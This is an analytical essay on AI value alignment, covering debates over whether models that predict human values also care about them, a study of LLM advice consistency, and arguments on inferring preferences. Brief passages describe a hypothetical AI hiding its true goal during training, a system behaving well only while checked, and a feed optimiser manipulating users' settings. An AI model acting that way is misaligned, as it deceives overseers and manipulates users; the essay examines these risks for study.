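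By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what users intended and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett stressed that it gave these answers on request, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Developers could therefore ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an average person. The institute's writers had expected two hard problems, specifying such a function and getting an AI to pursue it, and Barnett argued that the first had turned out to be easier than they thought. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

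Yudkowsky, replying to Barnett, said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions, and that better predictions are essentially no help with this. Soares had already said, in a remark Barnett quotes, that an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

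Bensinger explained why an AI might know what humans value without caring about it. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about economics and biochemistry too, so training on almost any demanding task will tend to correct the problem. Not valuing human welfare, however, doesn't make an AI worse at astrophysics. General training can therefore teach an AI what humans value as a by-product, but making it committed to those values requires training aimed at that goal.

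One commenter objected that developers control the training signal, so if half the training examples reward decent behaviour, a model is penalised for indecency just as it is for false beliefs. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose real goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which believes it will calculate more of them by doing what its programmers want. During training it would behave exactly like an AI with the intended goal, so rewarding good behaviour couldn't favour one over the other. The commenter replied that a hidden goal of this kind would have to come from somewhere, and that models acquire only the tendencies their training reinforces. A test of value recognition can't settle this dispute, because both of Bensinger's AIs would get the same score.

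Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks GPT-4 may understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as a person's might. Barnett also accepts that this wouldn't immediately make smarter systems easy to align. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik sees the difficulty as making powerful systems care robustly, without competing goals and under much stronger optimisation. This is probably the most useful way to frame the disagreement, because it doesn't require deciding first what GPT-4 wants.

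A high accuracy score gives less assurance under optimisation. Suppose developers use a language model to veto harmful plans, and it wrongly approves 1% of them. That would be an excellent test result, but if a planning system generates 1,000 harmful plans and the model's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, because Yudkowsky's story was about capturing judgements that ordinary people already make. That is a fair reading of the story, but the calculation gives a separate reason to demand more, and it applies to human judges as well.

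Bensinger similarly argued that a short program could dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody would call that progress on alignment. Others in the discussion replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model's judgement into the system's own reasoning. That is an advantage, but developers would still need a method for making the rest of the system follow that judgement.

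### What models endorse and what they then advise

Researchers can at least test whether a model's advice fits the values it endorses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* does this with 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. The researchers removed explicit mentions of values from the situations, then gave each model three tasks:

1. Say whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values.
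2. Write a reply straight away ("fast").
3. Work through four steps of reasoning and then write a reply ("slow").

A judge built from two GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in each reply. The researchers compared these labels with the values the model had endorsed, using macro-F1 averaged over "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". The table gives the results for 500 of the situations.

| Model | Fast reply | Slow reply | Random labels |
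|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All four models did better than chance but far from perfectly, and three became slightly less consistent when they reasoned first. When GPT-4o reasoned first, stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in its reasoning but not in its advice, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may favour socially acceptable answers.

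The scores exaggerate the gap between what a model says and what it does. A reply that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral on that value, so a model that endorses six values and writes a short reply about two of them loses points without contradicting itself. Macro-F1 also tends to be low for values that a model nearly always endorses. If a model always says advice should encourage benevolence, and 90% of its replies do, its F1 is 0.95 for "encourage" but 0 for the other two classes. The average is 0.32, about the same as for random labels. This may be why benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed often, scored near the random level.

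The judge also makes mistakes, so even a perfectly consistent model would score below 1. The comparison between fast and slow replies is more trustworthy because the same judge scored both. This comparison is decent evidence that reasoning about values does not reliably make the reply reflect them, though the scores differ by only 0.02 to 0.045.

The researchers also tried automatic corrections, and rewriting the final reply to fit the endorsed values worked better than correcting the reasoning. Value recognition is useful here because a detector can flag a reply that departs from a list of values. But the detector that guided the rewriting was the same kind of judge that scored the results, so part of the improvement may come from fitting replies to the judge. The score also measures only consistency, so a model with terrible values could get a perfect score by acting on them.

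### Why predicting opinion doesn't settle what is right

Deciding which values a system should act on is a separate problem from recognising them, because texts record what people chose to say. An advertisement can express benevolence to sell insurance. A post demanding that a minority leave town may well express the value of societal security, and a good classifier should label it that way. A system that treated every value it recognised as an instruction would promote the demand.

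Asking people for verdicts doesn't remove the problem, since a majority can be prejudiced, as Delphi's critics pointed out. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, argues that any score for moral or aesthetic judgement replaces the question with a different one. We can measure whether people will say that something is beautiful, but that isn't the same as whether it is beautiful. Appointing wise judges raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide who is wise.

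Prewitt also describes how scores could rise without any improvement in the system. Suppose that 80% of people give the common answer to a question and a model always predicts that answer, so it matches 80% of them. If half of the dissenters then start to defer to the model instead of judging for themselves, the match rate, which is the standard measure of performance, rises to 90%. Agreement between two random people, which is the standard measure of data quality, rises from 68% to 82%.

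Prewitt goes too far in concluding that such measurements will never be worth taking seriously. A score can show that a system is bad at predicting what people think, which is a good reason not to use it to represent them. Some of Delphi's verdicts were mistakes by anyone's standard. But even a high score can't show that the people whose verdicts the system predicts are right.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone values

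Inferring people's values from what they do, instead of what they say, requires assumptions about how rational they are. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that without such assumptions, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and looks for a pair that fits:

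$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function fits a person's observed behaviour, such as reading angry posts until two in the morning every night, because there is always some planner that would turn that function into the behaviour.

| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Reading angry posts | Perfectly rationally |
| Sleep and calm | Rationally in the daytime, with weak self-control at night |
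| Avoiding angry posts | By always doing the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit |

Each row predicts the same behaviour, so a system that accepted any of them could predict the person's clicks with 100% accuracy. But a helpful system should supply more angry posts if the top row is true and fewer if the second is. Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that machine learning is good at predicting observable signals but less good at inferring the hidden variables behind them.

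The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to add "and they value exactly what they do" or "and they value nothing". These absurd explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible. Reversing an explanation is cheap too. If $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite, then

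$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so an explanation with the opposite values is about as simple as the original.

The sensible explanation, in which the person values sleep but has weak self-control, is probably longer because it has to specify when their self-control fails and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and their result assumes a reasonable programming language. Even without this claim about length, simplicity can't separate a person's values from their opposites.

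To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which values are likely or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The reward models used to train chatbots also rely on such an assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a labeller's choices reflect a single set of scores with random errors, which works poorly when the errors are systematic.

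Asking the reader of angry posts what they want still requires assumptions, because their answer is also behaviour. An observer who trusts what people say in the morning over what they click at night is making a normative assumption, though one most people would accept. Labelled texts may help a little. Annotators use these shared assumptions when they interpret what a writer cares about, so a model trained on their labels could learn some of them. Its developers would still have to decide to trust those annotators.

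### The case for relying on human judgement anyway

Humans are still the only source of evidence about human values. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that this is true by definition. Something is a human value only if humans hold it, and an AI's action cannot be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it, even under the best conditions for judging it. They have in mind a long process in which selected people answer and discuss questions, an AI drafts principles from their answers, and the people review how those principles would apply. The AI could also point out inconsistencies in their criticisms. They do not claim that a random group of annotators under time pressure will be accurate.

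Charlie Steiner, commenting on their post, doubts that more careful procedures will make people accurate enough. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument. It isn't obvious that slow reflection shows what people really value either, since snap judgements may be an important part of being human. Steiner would prefer an AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. A sufficiently good AI could predict what a committee would decide about its plan, so the committee wouldn't need to meet.

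Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the prediction was right. This reply seems decisive for now. The check is the same kind of test that researchers run on value classifiers, and a committee's inconsistency would limit the score in the same way. A system might also behave well during the check and differently afterwards, which is a reason to keep checking after release.

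This defence of human judgement is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. People can be the only source of evidence about their values even though that evidence cannot be interpreted without assumptions.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most alignment research avoids these questions by working with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers on learning from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 that focus on value alignment, and two of the researchers annotated each paper.

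| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.37 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Names no particular group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.22 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.43 |

Smart and colleagues object that this turns complex, culturally situated ideas into binary choices. The critique is plausible, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The review gives the average agreement as about 85%, while the fifteen figures in its table average 70%. The annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing. They discussed some disagreements and left others unresolved, and they say they don't claim to have built an objective survey.

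The sample matters more than the agreement when interpreting the 82%, because all four starting papers describe training systems on people's preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them will tend to do the same. The 82% therefore applies to research that follows this method, and the share in alignment research as a whole could be much lower. It is still striking that so many papers about value alignment don't define values.

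In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue on philosophical grounds against using preferences as a substitute for values. They hold that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot. A labeller's choice between two answers shows which one they preferred, but not why. Two labellers may prefer the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is kind, and they will disagree when honesty and kindness conflict.

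Some values are also hard to place on one scale. Someone choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may not prefer either to the other. If they were exactly indifferent, a slightly higher salary in medicine should make them prefer it, but often it doesn't. Their preferences are then incomplete, which a single score per option can't represent. A reward model would give the two careers almost equal scores, so the extra salary would determine which scored higher.

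Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They argue that a general assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role, much as people expect different things of a doctor and a referee. Their reason is that a person's preferences change, conflict from one setting to another, and may be unacceptable to others. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards, which would lead to many AI systems with different standards rather than a single system aligned with the combined preferences of humanity.

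Developers then ask annotators whether an answer breaks an agreed rule, such as one against giving false reassurance, instead of which answer they prefer overall. People can often agree on whether an answer breaks the rule even when their preferences differ. Detailed guidelines increased agreement in this way in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

However, researchers supplied the guidelines in that experiment, and nobody had to negotiate them. People who disagree deeply may fail to agree, or may agree only on wording so vague that the dispute returns when someone applies it. Those with more time and power may also dominate the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and these problems seem to be the hardest on that agenda.

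### Four ways to handle one 80 to 20 split

Suppose a platform with 1,000 users wants to move posts that express humility higher in people's feeds. Of these users, 800 see humility in the post "Not every disability is visible!" and 200 don't.

| Approach | What happens to the post | Users whose own reading it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Moves up for everybody | 800 |
| Individual tailoring | Moves up for each user predicted to see humility | 1,000 if the predictions are perfect, 900 if they are 90% accurate |
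| Negotiated rule | Moves up for everybody or for nobody, depending on the rule | 800 or 200 |
| Several answers side by side | Stays where it was, with a note that 80% of readers see humility | Everybody's reading appears, but the platform follows none |

The majority label is the right choice if the 200 were careless, but if their reading is stable, it overrules them on every similar post. The platform should check how consistent they are before it adopts the majority label.

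Tailoring accommodates a stable minority only when the predictions are accurate enough. In this example, they must be more than 80% accurate to match more users than the majority label would. Tailoring also carries the privacy risk described earlier, and it can't settle decisions that apply to everyone.

A negotiated rule would move the post up if the users agreed that reminding people not to judge by appearances counts as humility, but not if they adopted Schwartz's narrower definition, which concerns one's own insignificance. That rule might contradict 800 people's reading of the post, but they could still accept it because they had a say in it and can predict how it will apply. Unlike a majority label, a rule can also deliberately protect a minority with more at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention approaches that prioritise the worst off, or that look for principles everyone has reason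 to accept.

Showing several answers works well when a user has asked a question. An assistant that reported the 80 to 20 split and each side's reasons would avoid Delphi's tendency to present contested verdicts as settled. A feed, however, has to put one post at the top. The platform could let users choose among several feeds, but most people would probably keep the default, which someone still has to pick.

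### Ranking a feed by the values in its posts

Feed ranking combines these problems, though its mistakes are usually mild. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers describe recommender systems designed to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that these are the most rewarding. That assumption fails for the reader of angry posts, and adding value labels to the ranking could correct for this.

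In a simple version, a post's score is the predicted chance that the user will engage with it, plus 0.1 for each point of humility on a scale from 0 to 6. An angry post with a 60% chance of engagement and no humility scores 0.6. The disability post, with a 40% chance of engagement and a humility rating of 4, scores 0.8 and appears above it. For a user who would rate its humility at 1, it should score only 0.5 and appear below the angry post. A platform that used one rating for everybody would place the disability post one position too high for this user, which is far less serious than wrongly removing it.

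The weight of 0.1 matters more than the accuracy of the rating, and no set of value labels contains it. Someone can recognise humility in posts without wanting more of it in their feed. The platform could let users set the weight, which would respect their stated wishes, or set it for them, which would require a reason they could accept.

Ranking posts by the values they express would also change what people write. Advertisers and campaigners would soon learn that humble wording moves posts up, and the feed could fill with insincere humility. A classifier could still label these posts correctly, because a post can express humility whether or not its writer is sincere.

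A more ambitious system, which tried to keep users satisfied over months, would raise a problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe for AI assistants. Suppose that it earns a reward $R(s_t, c_t)$ at each moment, where $s_t$ is the state of the feed and $c_t$ is the user's current settings, and that it maximises the total:

$$U = \sum_t R(s_t, c_t)$$

The system then has an incentive to change the settings as well as satisfy them. If users who ask for novelty are easier to please than users who ask for humility, the system gains by nudging people towards novelty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have preferences only among outcomes with the same sequence of settings, so that the systems gain nothing by steering users from one setting to another. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

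Epstein and colleagues measured how well readers' ratings can be predicted, but good predictions can't show whether a value-ranked feed serves its users. A better test would be to assign the new feed to some users at random and ask all users several weeks later whether they were glad of what they had seen. Treating their answers as better evidence than late-night clicks is a normative assumption, which the platform should state openly so that users can object.
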